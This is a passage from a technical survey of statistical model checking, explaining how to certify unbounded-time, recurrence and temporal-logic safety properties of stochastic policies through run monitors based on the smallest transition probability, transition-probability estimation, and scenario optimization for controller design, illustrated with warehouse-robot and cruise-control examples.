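The certificate doesn't cover step 1,001. The same data are compatible with a policy that always drives off the edge at that step, perhaps because a counter in its memory overflows. If the tester knows that the chance of a fall is the same at every step, the data also limit that chance to about 3 in 10 million. Even then, p could be 0, because any constant chance above zero eventually leads to a fall.

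### Cutting runs short

The simplest way to handle an until property is to set a maximum run length and count undecided runs as failures. Arora and Rao (2019) point out in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until* that this can make the result less accurate. Users of the model checker PRISM had to choose the length themselves, but according to Iowa State University's project page *Probabilistic Model Checking*, they can't in general choose one that guarantees a correct estimate. Researchers there developed a tool that first looks for a suitable limit and then uses it to estimate the property.

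Other methods raise the limit until the estimate stops changing. In *Statistical Verification of Probabilistic Properties with Unbounded Until*, Younes, Clarke and Zuliani object that the stopping criteria are ad hoc. In the leaky warehouse, the probability of staying safe is practically 100% at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, so the estimate would seem settled long before the robot was likely to fall.

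In 2005, Koushik Sen, Mahesh Viswanathan and Gul Agha proposed stopping each run at random, with a fixed probability at every step. All runs then end, but some of them end before reaching a goal that they would otherwise have reached. A small example from Younes and colleagues shows the effect. At each step, a system reaches the goal with probability 0.1, enters a dead end with probability 0.5 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. The true probability of success is

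0.1 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.4² + …) = 1/6, or 16.7%.

With a stopping probability of 0.1 before each step, only 0.09/(1 − 0.36) = 14.1% of runs reach the goal. The example requires a success rate of at least 15%, so a tester who used the uncorrected fraction would reject a system that meets the requirement. Sen and colleagues knew about this bias and derived a bound on it, but the bound depends on the size of the model, and Younes and colleagues consider it too loose to be useful.

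Their method had a more serious error in how it used sampling to check whether the probability of reaching the goal is zero. *A bounded statistical approach for model checking of unbounded until properties* (He, Jennings and colleagues, 2010) reports that this check is valid only for models without loops. The check also depends on a parameter that users are unlikely to set correctly.

Models without loops are easy because a run can visit each state at most once, so the number of states acts as a time limit. In a loop, a run has unlimited chances to take an exit, however small its probability. If we stop each run in the leaky warehouse with probability 0.001 per step, only about one run in a million ends in a fall. A check based on a few thousand such runs would almost certainly conclude that falls are impossible. Stopping runs at random was also slow, which the overview *Statistical Model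 Checking* (2010) attributes to the extra probabilities this method adds to the model.

### Random termination with weights

Younes and colleagues kept the random stopping but removed the bias. If a run stops with probability t at each step, a run that would reach the goal after L steps continues that long with probability (1 − t)ᴸ. So they count each successful run of L steps as 1/(1 − t)ᴸ successes instead of one. The two factors cancel on average, as the weights do in importance sampling. They trace the idea to a method that John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam devised in the 1940s for inverting matrices.

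The difficulty is that a few long runs can have enormous weights. Let f(L) be the probability that the original system first reaches the goal at step L. The average of the squared weight is

Σ f(L) · (1 − t)ᴸ · (1 − t)⁻²ᴸ = Σ f(L) / (1 − t)ᴸ.

In a typical finite Markov chain, f(L) eventually shrinks about as fast as λᴸ, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities. The largest is always 1, and a λ close to 1 means the chain takes a long time to settle. The sum is finite only if t < 1 − λ, and Younes and colleagues state as a theorem that the estimate has finite variance if and only if this condition holds.

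In the leaky warehouse, λ is 1 − 10⁻⁹, so t has to be below one in a billion, and the average run lasts at least half a billion steps. If the tester uses t = 0.001, the estimate is still correct on average. But 99% of the time, a sample of 10,000 runs contains no fall, and the estimated probability of a fall is zero even though a fall is certain.

Younes and colleagues acknowledge that finding λ is usually no easier than calculating p. In one experiment, they computed λ for small versions of a model and used the results to choose t for larger ones. The confidence level is also approximate, because their procedure for choosing the number of runs reaches the stated level only in the limit as the error margin shrinks to zero.

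Daca and colleagues later tested the method on a chain with only 41 states, whose transitions all have probability at least 1/2. With t = 0.001, the answer was wrong. With t = 0.0001 and 0.00001, the program exceeded its time or memory limit, whereas PRISM's exact calculation took two seconds. Runs that continued to the goal took about 2.2 million steps on average, which is roughly the average number of fair coin tosses needed to get twenty heads in a row.

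### Using the transition graph

Younes and colleagues' other method uses the transition graph, which contains every possible transition but need not include the probabilities. The method finds all the states from which the goal is reachable. As soon as a run enters any other state, the method stops it and counts it as a failure. In a finite Markov chain, every run then ends with probability 1 and each result is correct, so the usual guarantees for time-bounded properties apply whatever the value of λ.

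A method by He and colleagues converts the unbounded property into a bounded one on a modified model. Daca and colleagues note that this conversion also requires the graph. Arora and Rao use the graph to recognize when a run has entered a small part of the system, then calculate the exact probability of success from there. Their algorithm still cuts off runs that exceed a maximum length.

With the graph, we can distinguish the two warehouses without sampling. The sealed warehouse has no path to the edge, so p = 1. In the leaky warehouse, there is a path to the edge from everywhere on the circuit, so the robot is certain to fall.

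The graph of a real system can be very large. Younes and colleagues tested a model of a server that visits several stations in turn, where stations can fail permanently. The requirement was that station 1 is served before station 2 with probability at least 0.4. If both stations fail before either is served, the run never settles the question. With 16 stations, the model has about a billion states, and PRISM's numerical calculation needed more than the computer's 8 GB of memory. Graph analysis combined with Wald's test needed much less memory and took about 1,200 runs. On a model of two connected queues, however, the graph analysis took so long that random termination was faster.

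Both models were written in a formal language, which lets a program work out the possible transitions without visiting the states one by one. A physics simulator has no such description. The graph is also not enough if the probabilities change over time. Younes and colleagues give an example in which the chance of reaching the goal is 1/3 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/27 at the third and so on. About 56% of runs never reach the goal, even though it is always reachable.

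### Using the number of states and the smallest probability

A tester who doesn't have the graph may still know the number of states |S| and the smallest transition probability p_min. These two numbers are enough to calculate a safe run length in advance. If the goal is reachable from a state, the shortest path to it visits no state twice, so it has at most m = |S| − 1 steps. Each step has a probability of at least p_min, so the chance of reaching the goal within m steps is at least p_minᵐ.

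If a run continues for k blocks of m steps and the goal remains reachable throughout, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is at most (1 − p_minᵐ)ᵏ. To keep this chance to at most γ, it is enough to continue for about

m · ln(1/γ) / p_minᵐ steps.

After that, the tester can count an undecided run as a failure, with a probability of at most γ of being wrong.

The length grows exponentially with the number of states because a limit based only on that number and p_min has to allow for the worst case, in which the only route to the goal requires m improbable steps in a row. With ten states, p_min = 0.01 and γ = 0.01, the formula gives about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps. For the chain with 41 states, it gives about 200 trillion, although the average run needed only 2.2 million. Daca and colleagues excluded an earlier method that used such a limit, by Brázdil and colleagues, from their comparison because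 it timed out on even the smallest benchmarks.

The table compares what a tester can do with each kind of knowledge.

| Knowledge beyond the runs | What the tester can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Certify a property with a time limit | No guarantee for unbounded properties |
| Second-largest eigenvalue λ | Choose a stopping probability that keeps the variance finite | λ is usually as hard to find as p, and the confidence level is approximate |
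| Number of states and p_min | Calculate a sufficient run length in advance | The length grows exponentially with the number of states |
| p_min alone | Judge during a run whether it can still leave the states it keeps revisiting | The tester has to recognize each state when the run returns to it |
| Transition graph | Stop each run once the goal is out of reach | The graph may be unavailable or too large |
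| Transition graph with all probabilities | Calculate p exactly, without sampling | The calculation may need too much time or memory |

### Choosing a horizon

No robot works forever, so a tester may prefer to choose a horizon, a number of steps that covers the whole deployment, and certify the rule up to that point. The property is then bounded, and the impossibility result does not rule out certifying it. If a robot works for only an hour, or 36,000 steps, its chance of falling in the leaky warehouse is 0.0036%, so the difference between the two warehouses hardly matters.

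The reply fails if the horizon is shorter than the deployment. At ten steps per second, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds. Over five years of continuous work, or about 1.6 billion steps, the robot in the leaky warehouse has a 79% chance of falling. The certificate of 0.03% is still correct, but it covers only the first 100 seconds.

Resetting the robot can extend the certificate. If staff return it to the tested starting conditions every 1,000 steps, an eight-hour day consists of 288 separate runs, and the certificate limits the chance of a fall during the day to about 8.3%. Without resets, later periods begin in states that the test runs may never have reached, for example with a nearly empty battery or worn wheels.

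The tester could also use the same ten million steps for fewer, longer runs. If none of them contains a fall, the limits at 95% confidence are as follows.

| Horizon in steps | Number of runs | Certified limit on the chance of a fall | True chance in the leaky warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 26% | 0.1% |
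| 10,000,000 | 1 | 95% | 1% |

To keep the limit at 0.03%, the tester needs 10,000 runs whatever the horizon, so the total number of steps grows in proportion to the horizon. A one-year horizon requires about 3.2 trillion steps. At 10,000 steps per second, roughly the speed of PyDSMC's Minigrid tests, that would take ten years on one processor or about nine hours on 10,000 processors. This may be feasible in simulation, but on a physical robot each run would take a year.

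As in the Minigrid test, a horizon makes estimates of success cautious but estimates of failure optimistic. Younes and colleagues' model of two queues requires that the second queue fill up before the first with probability at most 0.03. Cutting runs short lowers the estimate of that probability, so a tester could approve a system that violates the requirement. For a recurrence property, a horizon changes the property itself, for example from "return to the charger infinitely often" to "return at least once every 2,000 steps".

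The risk of a fall also grows with the number of robots. If a thousand robots work continuously in leaky warehouses, one falls about every 28 hours on average. To keep the chance of any fall in the fleet during a given period to 1%, the tester would have to certify that each robot's chance of falling in that period is at most about 0.001%, which takes roughly 300,000 runs without a fall.

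## Protocols and grid worlds: checking eventual and recurring behaviour with one known number

A certificate for a horizon of one year doesn't cover what the robot does afterwards. To certify a rule with no time limit, the tester needs information beyond the runs themselves. The method of Daca and colleagues needs a single number, the smallest transition probability p_min, and works for Markov chains with finitely many states. They tried it mostly on models of communication protocols and distributed algorithms, and also on a grid world.

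### Where a run ends up

A bottom strongly connected component, or BSCC, is a set of states that can all reach one another and have no transition out of the set. With probability 1, a run of a finite Markov chain enters a BSCC and then visits each of its states infinitely often. In the sealed warehouse, the robot's circuit is a BSCC. In the leaky one, the circuit has an exit, so the only BSCC is the state where the robot lies after its fall.

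A run that enters a BSCC that doesn't contain the goal will never reach the goal, so the tester can stop it and count a failure. Recognizing a BSCC is difficult without the transition graph, but p_min helps. If a set of states has an exit, the run takes it with probability at least p_min each time it leaves the state where the exit begins. So if a run has left every state in the set hundreds of times without getting out of the set, that is evidence that there is no exit.

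### The monitor, step by step

Daca and colleagues check each run with a monitor while it is in progress.

1. Record all the states and transitions of the run so far as a graph.
2. Look for a set of states at the end of the run that is a BSCC of this recorded graph. This set is the candidate. There is none just after the run enters a new state, because the graph doesn't yet contain a transition out of that state.
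3. Number the candidates in order of appearance. When the i-th one appears, set all the counts to zero and calculate k_i = (i − log₂ δ) / (−log₂(1 − p_min)).
4. Stop the run once it has left every state of the candidate at least k_i times. If the run gets out of the candidate first, discard it and wait for the next one.

Here δ is the largest acceptable chance of misjudging a single run. Suppose a run visits the states s, t, u, t, t, u, t, u. The set {t, u} becomes the first candidate when the run first returns to t. Since then, the run has left t three times and u once, which is far too few for the monitor to stop. The table shows how many departures from each state the monitor requires for δ = 0.01.

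| p_min | First candidate | Tenth candidate | Hundredth candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 17 | 107 |
| 0.01 | 528 | 1,148 | 7,355 |
| 0.000001 | 5.3 million | 11.5 million | 73.9 million |

With p_min = 0.01, a run that settles into a loop of ten states can stop after roughly 5,300 steps in the loop. The run length calculated in advance from p_min and the number of states was about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps for a ten-state system. With p_min at one in a million, the run needs 53 million steps in the same loop before it can stop.

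### Why the error stays below δ

Suppose the i-th candidate is not a BSCC. Then at least one of its states, say t, has a transition out of the set with probability at least p_min. To stop the run wrongly, the monitor must see it leave t at least k_i times without taking that transition. Because the next state depends only on the present one, each departure is a fresh draw, so the probability of this is at most

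(1 − p_min)^(k_i) = 2^(−i + log₂ δ) = δ/2ⁱ.

A run may pass through many false candidates, and the monitor could stop at any of them. The total chance of a wrong stop is at most

δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ.

The required number of departures, k_i, has to increase with i because the tester doesn't know how many false candidates a run will meet. The counts restart from zero for each candidate because a set becomes a candidate only after the run has stayed inside it for a while, so counting the earlier visits would bias the test in its favour. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states in the candidate, because one state with an exit is enough for the argument and the monitor requires k_i departures from every state.

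The proof fails if the tester's value of p_min is too high. Suppose the tester uses 0.01, but an exit has a probability of 0.001. The chance of missing that exit 528 times in a row is then 59%, instead of the intended 0.5%. A value that is too low keeps the guarantee but makes the runs longer.

### From runs to a verdict

For the property "eventually reach the goal", a run that gets there is certainly a success. Only a verdict of failure can be wrong. If p̃ is the probability that the procedure counts a run as a success, then

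p − δ ≤ p̃ ≤ p.

Daca and colleagues pass these verdicts to Wald's sequential test. To decide whether p is at least θ + w or at most θ − w, the test must distinguish p̃ ≥ θ + w − δ from p̃ ≤ θ − w, so the width of its indifference region shrinks from 2w to 2w − δ. More runs can't remove the error δ, because every run has it.

### Recurrence and the rest of temporal logic

A finite run alone can't show whether the robot satisfies the rule "return to the charger infinitely often", but knowing which BSCC the run has entered is enough to decide. If that BSCC contains the charger, the robot returns there infinitely often with probability 1; otherwise it never returns.

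Other rules depend on what has already happened. One example is "every order is eventually followed by a delivery", or □(order → ◇delivery). We can't tell from a robot's position alone whether an order is outstanding, so the tester adds a small machine with two states, "clear" and "waiting". An order switches it to "waiting" and a delivery switches it back. The run satisfies the rule if the machine is in "clear" infinitely often.

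This machine is a simple case of a deterministic Rabin automaton, and every formula of linear temporal logic can be translated into such an automaton. A Rabin automaton has finitely many states and a list of pairs (E, F), where E and F are sets of its states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the states in E only finitely often and some state in F infinitely often. The delivery example has one pair, where E is empty and F contains only "clear". For "eventually stay in the charging room forever", E contains "outside" and F contains "inside".

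The tester then combines the state of the chain and the state of the automaton into one state. *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026) calls this product construction the de facto standard algorithm for such properties. The automaton makes no random choices, so the combined chain has the same transition probabilities and p_min as the original. A BSCC of the combined chain is accepting if, for some pair, it contains no state from E and at least one from F. Since a run visits every state of its BSCC infinitely often, p equals the probability of reaching an accepting BSCC. The monitor runs as before, and when it stops, the tester checks whether the candidate is accepting.

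The error can now go in either direction. Suppose the robot circles through an area with the charger, and the monitor misses an exit to an area without one. The run counts as a success although the robot will eventually stop returning. If the two areas change places, a run that satisfies the rule counts as a failure. The bound becomes

p − δ ≤ p̃ ≤ p + δ,

and the indifference region shrinks by δ at both ends, to 2w − 2δ. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the sequential test needs about 23% more runs when p is at the edge of the region. With δ = 0.009, it would need about a hundred times as many, and with δ = 0.01 no gap would remain. A small δ is usually the better choice, because the length of a run grows only with its logarithm. With p_min = 0.01, reducing δ from 0.001 to 0.0001 adds about 229 departures from each state to the 757 that the first candidate already requires.

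Daca and colleagues also extend the method to the long-run average reward, which takes much more data because the tester has to estimate the transition probabilities inside the BSCC as well as recognize it. For a BSCC of five states with p_min = 0.5, their settings require about 305,000 visits to each state, whereas nine are enough to recognize the BSCC if it is the first candidate.

### Benchmarks

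Daca and colleagues built the monitor into the model checker PRISM and compared it with three other methods: stopping runs at random with probability 0.0001 per step, sampling using the transition graph, and PRISM's exact calculation. They set w, α and β to 0.01 and δ to 0.001, with limits of 15 minutes and 5 GB of memory. The table gives some of the results for eventually reaching a goal.

| Model | p_min | Average run with monitor | Monitor | Random stopping | Sampling with graph | Exact |
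|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth device discovery | 0.0078 | 1,391 steps | 5.0 s | 109 s | Time-out | Time-out |
| Contract signing | 0.5 | 1,401 steps | 31 s | Time-out | Time-out | Time-out |
| Message retransmission | 0.01 | 61,999 steps | 89 s | 16 s | Time-out | Time-out |
| Leader election | 0.00000056 | 7 steps | 153 s | 175 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Self-stabilizing ring | 0.00000047 | 46 steps | 570 s | Time-out | 505 s | 1.4 s |
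| Grid world | 0.001 | 637 steps | 5.8 s | 109 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Long chains ending in rings of 500 states | 0.5 | 177,777 steps | 431 s | 219 s | 3.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Chain of 41 states | 0.5 | – | Time-out | Time-out | 514 s | 2.0 s |

The contract-signing model has about 1.7 quadrillion states, and only the monitor finished within the time limit. The monitor failed on the 41-state chain, as random stopping already had.

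Some of the good results owe little to the stopping rule. In the leader-election model, p_min is so small that the monitor would need more than 13 million departures from each state to stop a run. But the average run lasted seven steps, so these runs must have ended at the goal. Daca and colleagues make a similar point about the grid world. Most of its BSCCs don't contain a goal, but runs rarely end up in them. (The long times for the self-stabilizing ring seem to come from a bug in PRISM's sampling code, which slowed down all the statistical methods.)

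When the property is about recurrence, runs can't end early in this way, because the monitor has to recognize a BSCC in every run. The results for these properties were more evenly divided.

| Model, with a temporal-logic property | Monitor | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth device discovery | 8.0 s | Time-out |
| Message retransmission | 90 s | Time-out |
| Contract signing | 7.0 s | Out of memory |
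| Leader election, smaller version | 277 s | 117 s |
| Self-stabilizing ring | Time-out | 2.0 s |
| Two connected queues | Time-out | 221 s |
| Grid world, smaller version | Time-out | 110 s |
| Long chains ending in rings of 500 states | 827 s | 2.0 s |

Daca and colleagues report twelve results for such properties, leaving out models on which both methods timed out. The monitor was faster in six, and the exact calculation was faster in the other six, including four where the monitor timed out.

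The size of the BSCCs explains much of this. For the first three models, the largest BSCC listed in the benchmark table is a single state. In the grid worlds, the largest BSCC grows with the square of the side length, from 89,000 states at length 300 to 250,000 at length 500. The smaller version has a side length of 100, so its largest BSCC probably has about 10,000 states. If p_min is again 0.001, the monitor needs about 7,600 departures from each state, so a run that ends in this BSCC would take at least 76 million steps. Some states may also be hard to reach from others. In the worst case, the expected time to get from one state of a BSCC to another grows exponentially with the size of the BSCC.

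### What carries over to a neural policy

The benchmarks are finite models with published transition probabilities. The method can apply to a neural policy if the policy acts in a small, discrete world. Suppose an agent moves on a grid with three obstacles, each of which moves to one of five neighbouring cells with equal probability. If the agent always takes the network's preferred action and nothing else is random, p_min is 0.2³ = 0.008, and the first candidate requires 660 departures from each state at δ = 0.01.

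If the policy samples its actions, p_min also depends on the probabilities the network gives them. The network usually ends in a softmax, which gives every action a probability above zero. If the least likely action has probability 0.0001, p_min can fall to 0.0000008 and the requirement rises to 6.6 million. The tester could always take the most likely action instead, but the certificate would then apply to a different policy.

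Runs can take a long time even on a modest grid. Gross and Spieker's grid, with an agent and two moving obstacles, had 15,625 states. If a policy kept returning to that many states equally often, with p_min = 0.01, each run would need about 8.25 million steps, or nearly 14 minutes at 10,000 steps per second. The exact check of that grid took 22 minutes in total, though it was for a property with a time limit.

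The method does not work for robots with continuous positions and speeds. A walking robot practically never returns to exactly the same joint angles and velocities, so no candidate appears. The same is true of a policy with a recurrent network if its internal state keeps changing. Normally distributed noise is also a problem because it has no smallest probability.

Dividing a continuous space into cells and counting visits to each cell doesn't prove that there is no exit, because the proof requires any exit to have a probability of at least p_min on every visit. If a robot can take an exit only from one corner of a cell, it may cross the cell thousands of times without coming near that corner, so the visits are not independent draws with the same chance of escape.

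The monitor also needs more memory than a simulator checking a time-bounded property. The simulator only has to store the current state and perhaps a little information about the past, but the monitor has to store every state in the candidate with its count. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by excluding models in which a run could circle forever among several states. It notes that handling other models would require checks that use more than a constant amount of memory.

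### Recent attempts to relax the conditions

*Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) removes the need to fix δ in advance. Its monitor checks whether a single run in progress, such as that of a robot already at work, will satisfy the formula. After each step, it gives a verdict and a confidence score. To reach the verdict, it finds the Markov chain most likely to have produced the states and transitions seen so far. In that chain, the run will satisfy the formula with probability either 0 or 1, which determines the verdict.

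The score is the recording's probability under this chain divided by its probability under the best-fitting chain that leads to the opposite verdict. Suppose the run has left some state 528 times, and p_min is 0.01. A hidden exit from that state with probability 0.01 would make the recording about 200 times less probable, so the score can't be much higher than 200 if such an exit would reverse the verdict. Fischer proves that the verdict is eventually correct and that the score then grows without limit. But the score is a likelihood ratio rather than an error probability, and the method still requires a finite chain and a known p_min.

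*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a policy reaches its target with probability 1. It also relies on p_min, and its bound on the expected time to reach the target grows exponentially with the distance to it, much like the run length calculated in advance from the number of states.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) deals with continuous states and uses a robustly invariant set instead of repeated states. This set is a region that the system cannot leave in one step under any possible disturbance, so a system that enters it stays there forever. If the region lies within the safe states, the tester only has to check that the system reaches it safely, which a finite run can show.

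The paper also proves that, for the systems it covers, such a region must exist if there is any state from which the system has a positive chance of staying safe forever. If there is no such state, the system is certain to fail eventually, as in the leaky warehouse. Instead of p_min, the tester needs to know the system's dynamics and the range of possible disturbances, in order to find the region and show that it holds against every disturbance. This knowledge is much harder to get for a walking robot with a neural controller than for a simple system with known equations.

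### Estimating each transition first

So far, every event outside the policy has had a definite probability, but some events don't, such as whether another driver cuts in or where an attacker strikes. If the tester leaves these choices open, the model is a Markov decision process even though the policy is fixed, and the question becomes how likely success is under the worst possible choices. Sampling whole runs estimates the probability of success for only one way of making the choices.

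*Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes* (Henriques, Martins and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that searches for the choices most likely to violate a time-bounded property. The program starts with random choices, makes those that often lead to a violation more probable, and repeats this several times. It then checks the resulting choices by ordinary sampling. If violations are too frequent, the program has found a counterexample. If they aren't, the search may have missed a worse set of choices, and repeating it only raises the tester's confidence. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) extends the use of learning to "until" properties without a time limit. Its method looks for a suitable cut-off time by checking the property and its negation together.

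D'Argenio and colleagues draw whole strategies at random and represent each one by a 32-bit number, which a hash function combines with the current state to pick an action. This takes very little memory, but in finite time it can only show that some strategy does at least as well as the best one found, because a better one may not have been drawn. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit numbers, too few to represent every strategy even in a system with 33 states and two choices in each, which has twice that many.

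Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, get both upper and lower limits by estimating the probability of each transition instead of judging whole runs. Their method covers games in which one player tries to reach a goal and an opponent tries to prevent it.

1. Sample runs, and count how often each action in each state leads to each next state.
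2. Use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a lower limit on the probability of every observed transition.
3. Calculate bounds on the probability of reaching the goal. Some probability is left over because the lower limits add up to less than 1. For the lower bound, assume that it always leads to failure, and for the upper bound, that it always leads to the goal.
4. If the bounds are too far apart, collect more runs and repeat.

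Suppose an action leads to the goal or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5, and that in five samples it led to the goal once and to the dead end four times. With an error probability of 0.1 per transition, Hoeffding's margin is 0.48, so the probability of the dead end is at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32 and that of the goal is at most 0.2 + 0.48 = 0.68. After 500 samples, the margin is below 0.05, and the bounds are typically around 0.45 for the dead end and 0.55 for the goal. An earlier method by Brázdil and colleagues would need more than a billion steps in this example before it could improve its first bound.

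Loops need special treatment here too, because if the players can stay in a set of states forever, the calculated upper bound might remain at 1 even though they never reach the goal. Such a set, called an end component, is the counterpart of a BSCC in models with choices. Ashok and colleagues adapt the rule based on p_min and require ln δ_T / ln(1 − p_min) samples of every action that seems to stay inside the set, where δ_T is the share of the error probability allotted to one transition. They pool the counts from all the runs, whereas the monitor of Daca and colleagues starts counting again in each run.

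Whenever the user stops the program, the interval it returns contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, although the interval may be as wide as 0 to 1. This guarantee holds even though the program checks the data repeatedly, because Ashok and colleagues halve the error probability at each round. This avoids the mistake that Kueffner and colleagues found in most other methods of this kind. With a particular sampling schedule, the program also eventually narrows the interval to any chosen width with probability 1, but that schedule requires an infeasible number of runs.

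Ashok and colleagues tested 16 models for 30 minutes each, first with only p_min and then also with the number of possible next states for every action. The table shows the interval width for five of the models.

| Model | States | Width with p_min only | Width with number of next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.009 | 0.0006 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.17 | 0.009 |
| wlan | 2,954 | 0.87 | 0 |
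| rabin | 27,766 | 0.026 | 0 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 1 | 0.006 |

With p_min alone, the interval's width fell below 0.1 in six of the 16 models and stayed at 1 in five. With the extra information, it fell below 0.1 in all 16 and below 0.01 in 15. The program no longer had to infer from missing observations that there were no more next states. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty. In the rabin model, the program with only p_min visited 4% of the states and still got a narrow interval.

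Meggendorfer and colleagues later reduced the number of samples needed in nine benchmark problems by factors of 2 to 134, and by more than ten in six of them. In one problem, 455 samples gave at least as narrow an interval as 61,140 previously gave. Better confidence intervals contributed relatively little, a factor of 1.2 to 1.44 in a separate comparison. Most of the gain came from using the transition graph, which shows that many probabilities don't affect the answer. For instance, if every route from a state eventually leads to the goal, the tester doesn't need to estimate how likely each route is. The tester can also merge a chain of several steps into one and estimate a single probability for it.

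These savings depend on knowing the transition graph. A tester who knows only p_min must first use part of δ to learn which transitions exist. Some of the savings were also achieved for intervals too wide to be useful. In one wireless-network problem, the new method needed 179,000 samples instead of 2.5 million, but the interval it had to match was 0.91 wide.

Unlike sampling whole runs, estimating transitions also requires the program to collect data on every transition that matters and store the counts. If no choices are left open and every run ends with a clear verdict, sampling whole runs is usually simpler.

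When the opponent's choices are left open, Ashok and colleagues also assume that the tester can choose the opponent's actions during the test, or that the opponent plays fairly. Otherwise, the opponent could hold back its best moves while the tester collects data, and the tester would have too little information about them.

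## Controllers designed from sampled disturbances: guarantees without a separate test set

Every certificate so far rests on runs that played no part in designing the policy. Curcio and colleagues drew fresh situations each time they checked a new candidate for their walking robots, which is easy in a simulator. But an engineer with 500 recordings of wind gusts can't draw more at will, and any recording kept back for testing can't be used for design. Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications*, used a single set of 500 samples for both design and certification. They designed a cruise controller for a car and certified, with 99% confidence, that it breaks its rule in at most 4.6% of cases.

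### A cruise controller for the largest possible disturbance

The car starts 60 metres behind another car, at 15 metres per second. Its distance and speed must be close to 58.75 and 16.4 after exactly three steps, and close to 57.75 and 15.6 after exactly four. In temporal logic, the rule is ○³B₁ ∧ ○⁴B₂, where ○ⁿ means "after exactly n steps" and B₁ and B₂ are circles of radius 0.32 around the two targets. The published disturbance ranges imply steps of half a second, so the task takes two seconds.

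The controller sets the driving force to a·distance + b·speed + c, within fixed limits. At every step, the speed of the car ahead and the rolling resistance vary by an amount proportional to a number r. The system's resilience is the largest r for which some controller satisfies the rule under every disturbance up to that size. To approximate it, Ait Si and colleagues drew disturbance sequences from a uniform distribution, each covering the whole task, and scaled them all by r. A numerical solver then searched for the a, b and c that allow the largest r while the car satisfies the rule under every sampled sequence.

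| Sampled sequences | Largest r | Support constraints | Limit on failures, 99% confidence | Limit on failures, 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 4 | 85.1% | 97.1% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | 8 | 20.2% | 30.7% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | 9 | 4.6% | 7.2% |

A support constraint is a sampled sequence whose removal would change the solution. With 500 samples, nine such sequences determine the controller, and the certificate depends on how many of them there are.

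The tolerated disturbance shrinks as the sample grows, because a larger sample contains more disturbance sequences that are hard to handle. At r = 0.0305, the speed of the car ahead varies by up to about 0.06 metres per second. The certificate covers random sequences of this size, and up to 4.6% of them may still make the controller fail. Resilience allows no failures, so the true resilience can't be above 0.0305 if the solver found the best solution.

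Some linear systems don't need samples. One example is a robot that must be in one region after two steps, in another from step 4 to step 6, and inside a larger area throughout. Ait Si and colleagues turned this into an ordinary optimization problem and found a controller that withstands every disturbance up to 0.0686, a guarantee that involves no δ. In a later paper, *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ait Si, Das and colleagues (2026) also calculated the control effort. Withstanding disturbances up to 0.0686 takes inputs of up to 1.0, while inputs of up to 0.25 are enough without disturbance. A fixed list of inputs, which can't react to what happens, withstands disturbances only up to 0.0458. The cruise controller needs sampling because air resistance grows with the square of the speed, which makes the system non-linear.

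### Why a perfect record in design proves little

Suppose a team tries 1,000 policies, each of which succeeds in 90% of runs, and gives each policy 50 trials of its own. A single policy passes all 50 with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.9⁵⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If the team picks that policy and applies the zero-failure rule to its 50 successes, it will certify a failure rate of at most 5.8% at 95% confidence, although the true rate is 10%. The rule is valid for a policy chosen before the trials, but the team chose this one because of its trial results.

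The simplest correction is the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. As in the zero-failure rule, each policy with a failure rate above η passes N runs with probability less than (1 − η)^N, so with M policies, the chance that any bad one passes is at most M(1 − η)^N. To keep this to at most δ, the team needs

N ≥ ln(M/δ) / (−ln(1 − η)).

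For M = 1,000, η = 10% and δ = 5%, this gives 94 runs, compared with 29 for a single policy chosen in advance. The team may use the same 94 disturbance sequences for all the policies, because the union bound doesn't require the policies' results to be independent of one another. It may also use any criterion to choose among the policies that pass.

The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of M, but M can be very large. A neural network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000,000 different forms. For the same η and δ, the formula requires about 210 million runs without a failure. A controller whose gains can take any real value has infinitely many forms, so the union bound doesn't apply.

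### Each sample as a constraint

In scenario optimization, the guarantee depends on the number of samples that determine the solution rather than the number of possible policies. The designer chooses d variables, such as the gains of a controller, to optimize an objective. Each sampled disturbance sequence, or scenario, adds the constraint that the controller must satisfy the rule under that sequence.

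The classical results apply to convex problems, in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes that such problems have at most d support constraints. With one variable, a single constraint stops the designer from increasing it. With two variables, the best point typically lies at a corner where two constraints meet. Other constraints may pass through the same corner, but removing any one of them would not move the best point.

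Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, gave an explicit bound on the probability V that a solution based on N random scenarios violates a fresh one. The argument starts with N + 1 scenarios in random order. If the solution for the first N violates the last one, then adding the last one changes the solution, so it must be a support constraint of the full set. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, and each is equally likely to come last. The average of V is therefore at most d/(N + 1), and by Markov's inequality

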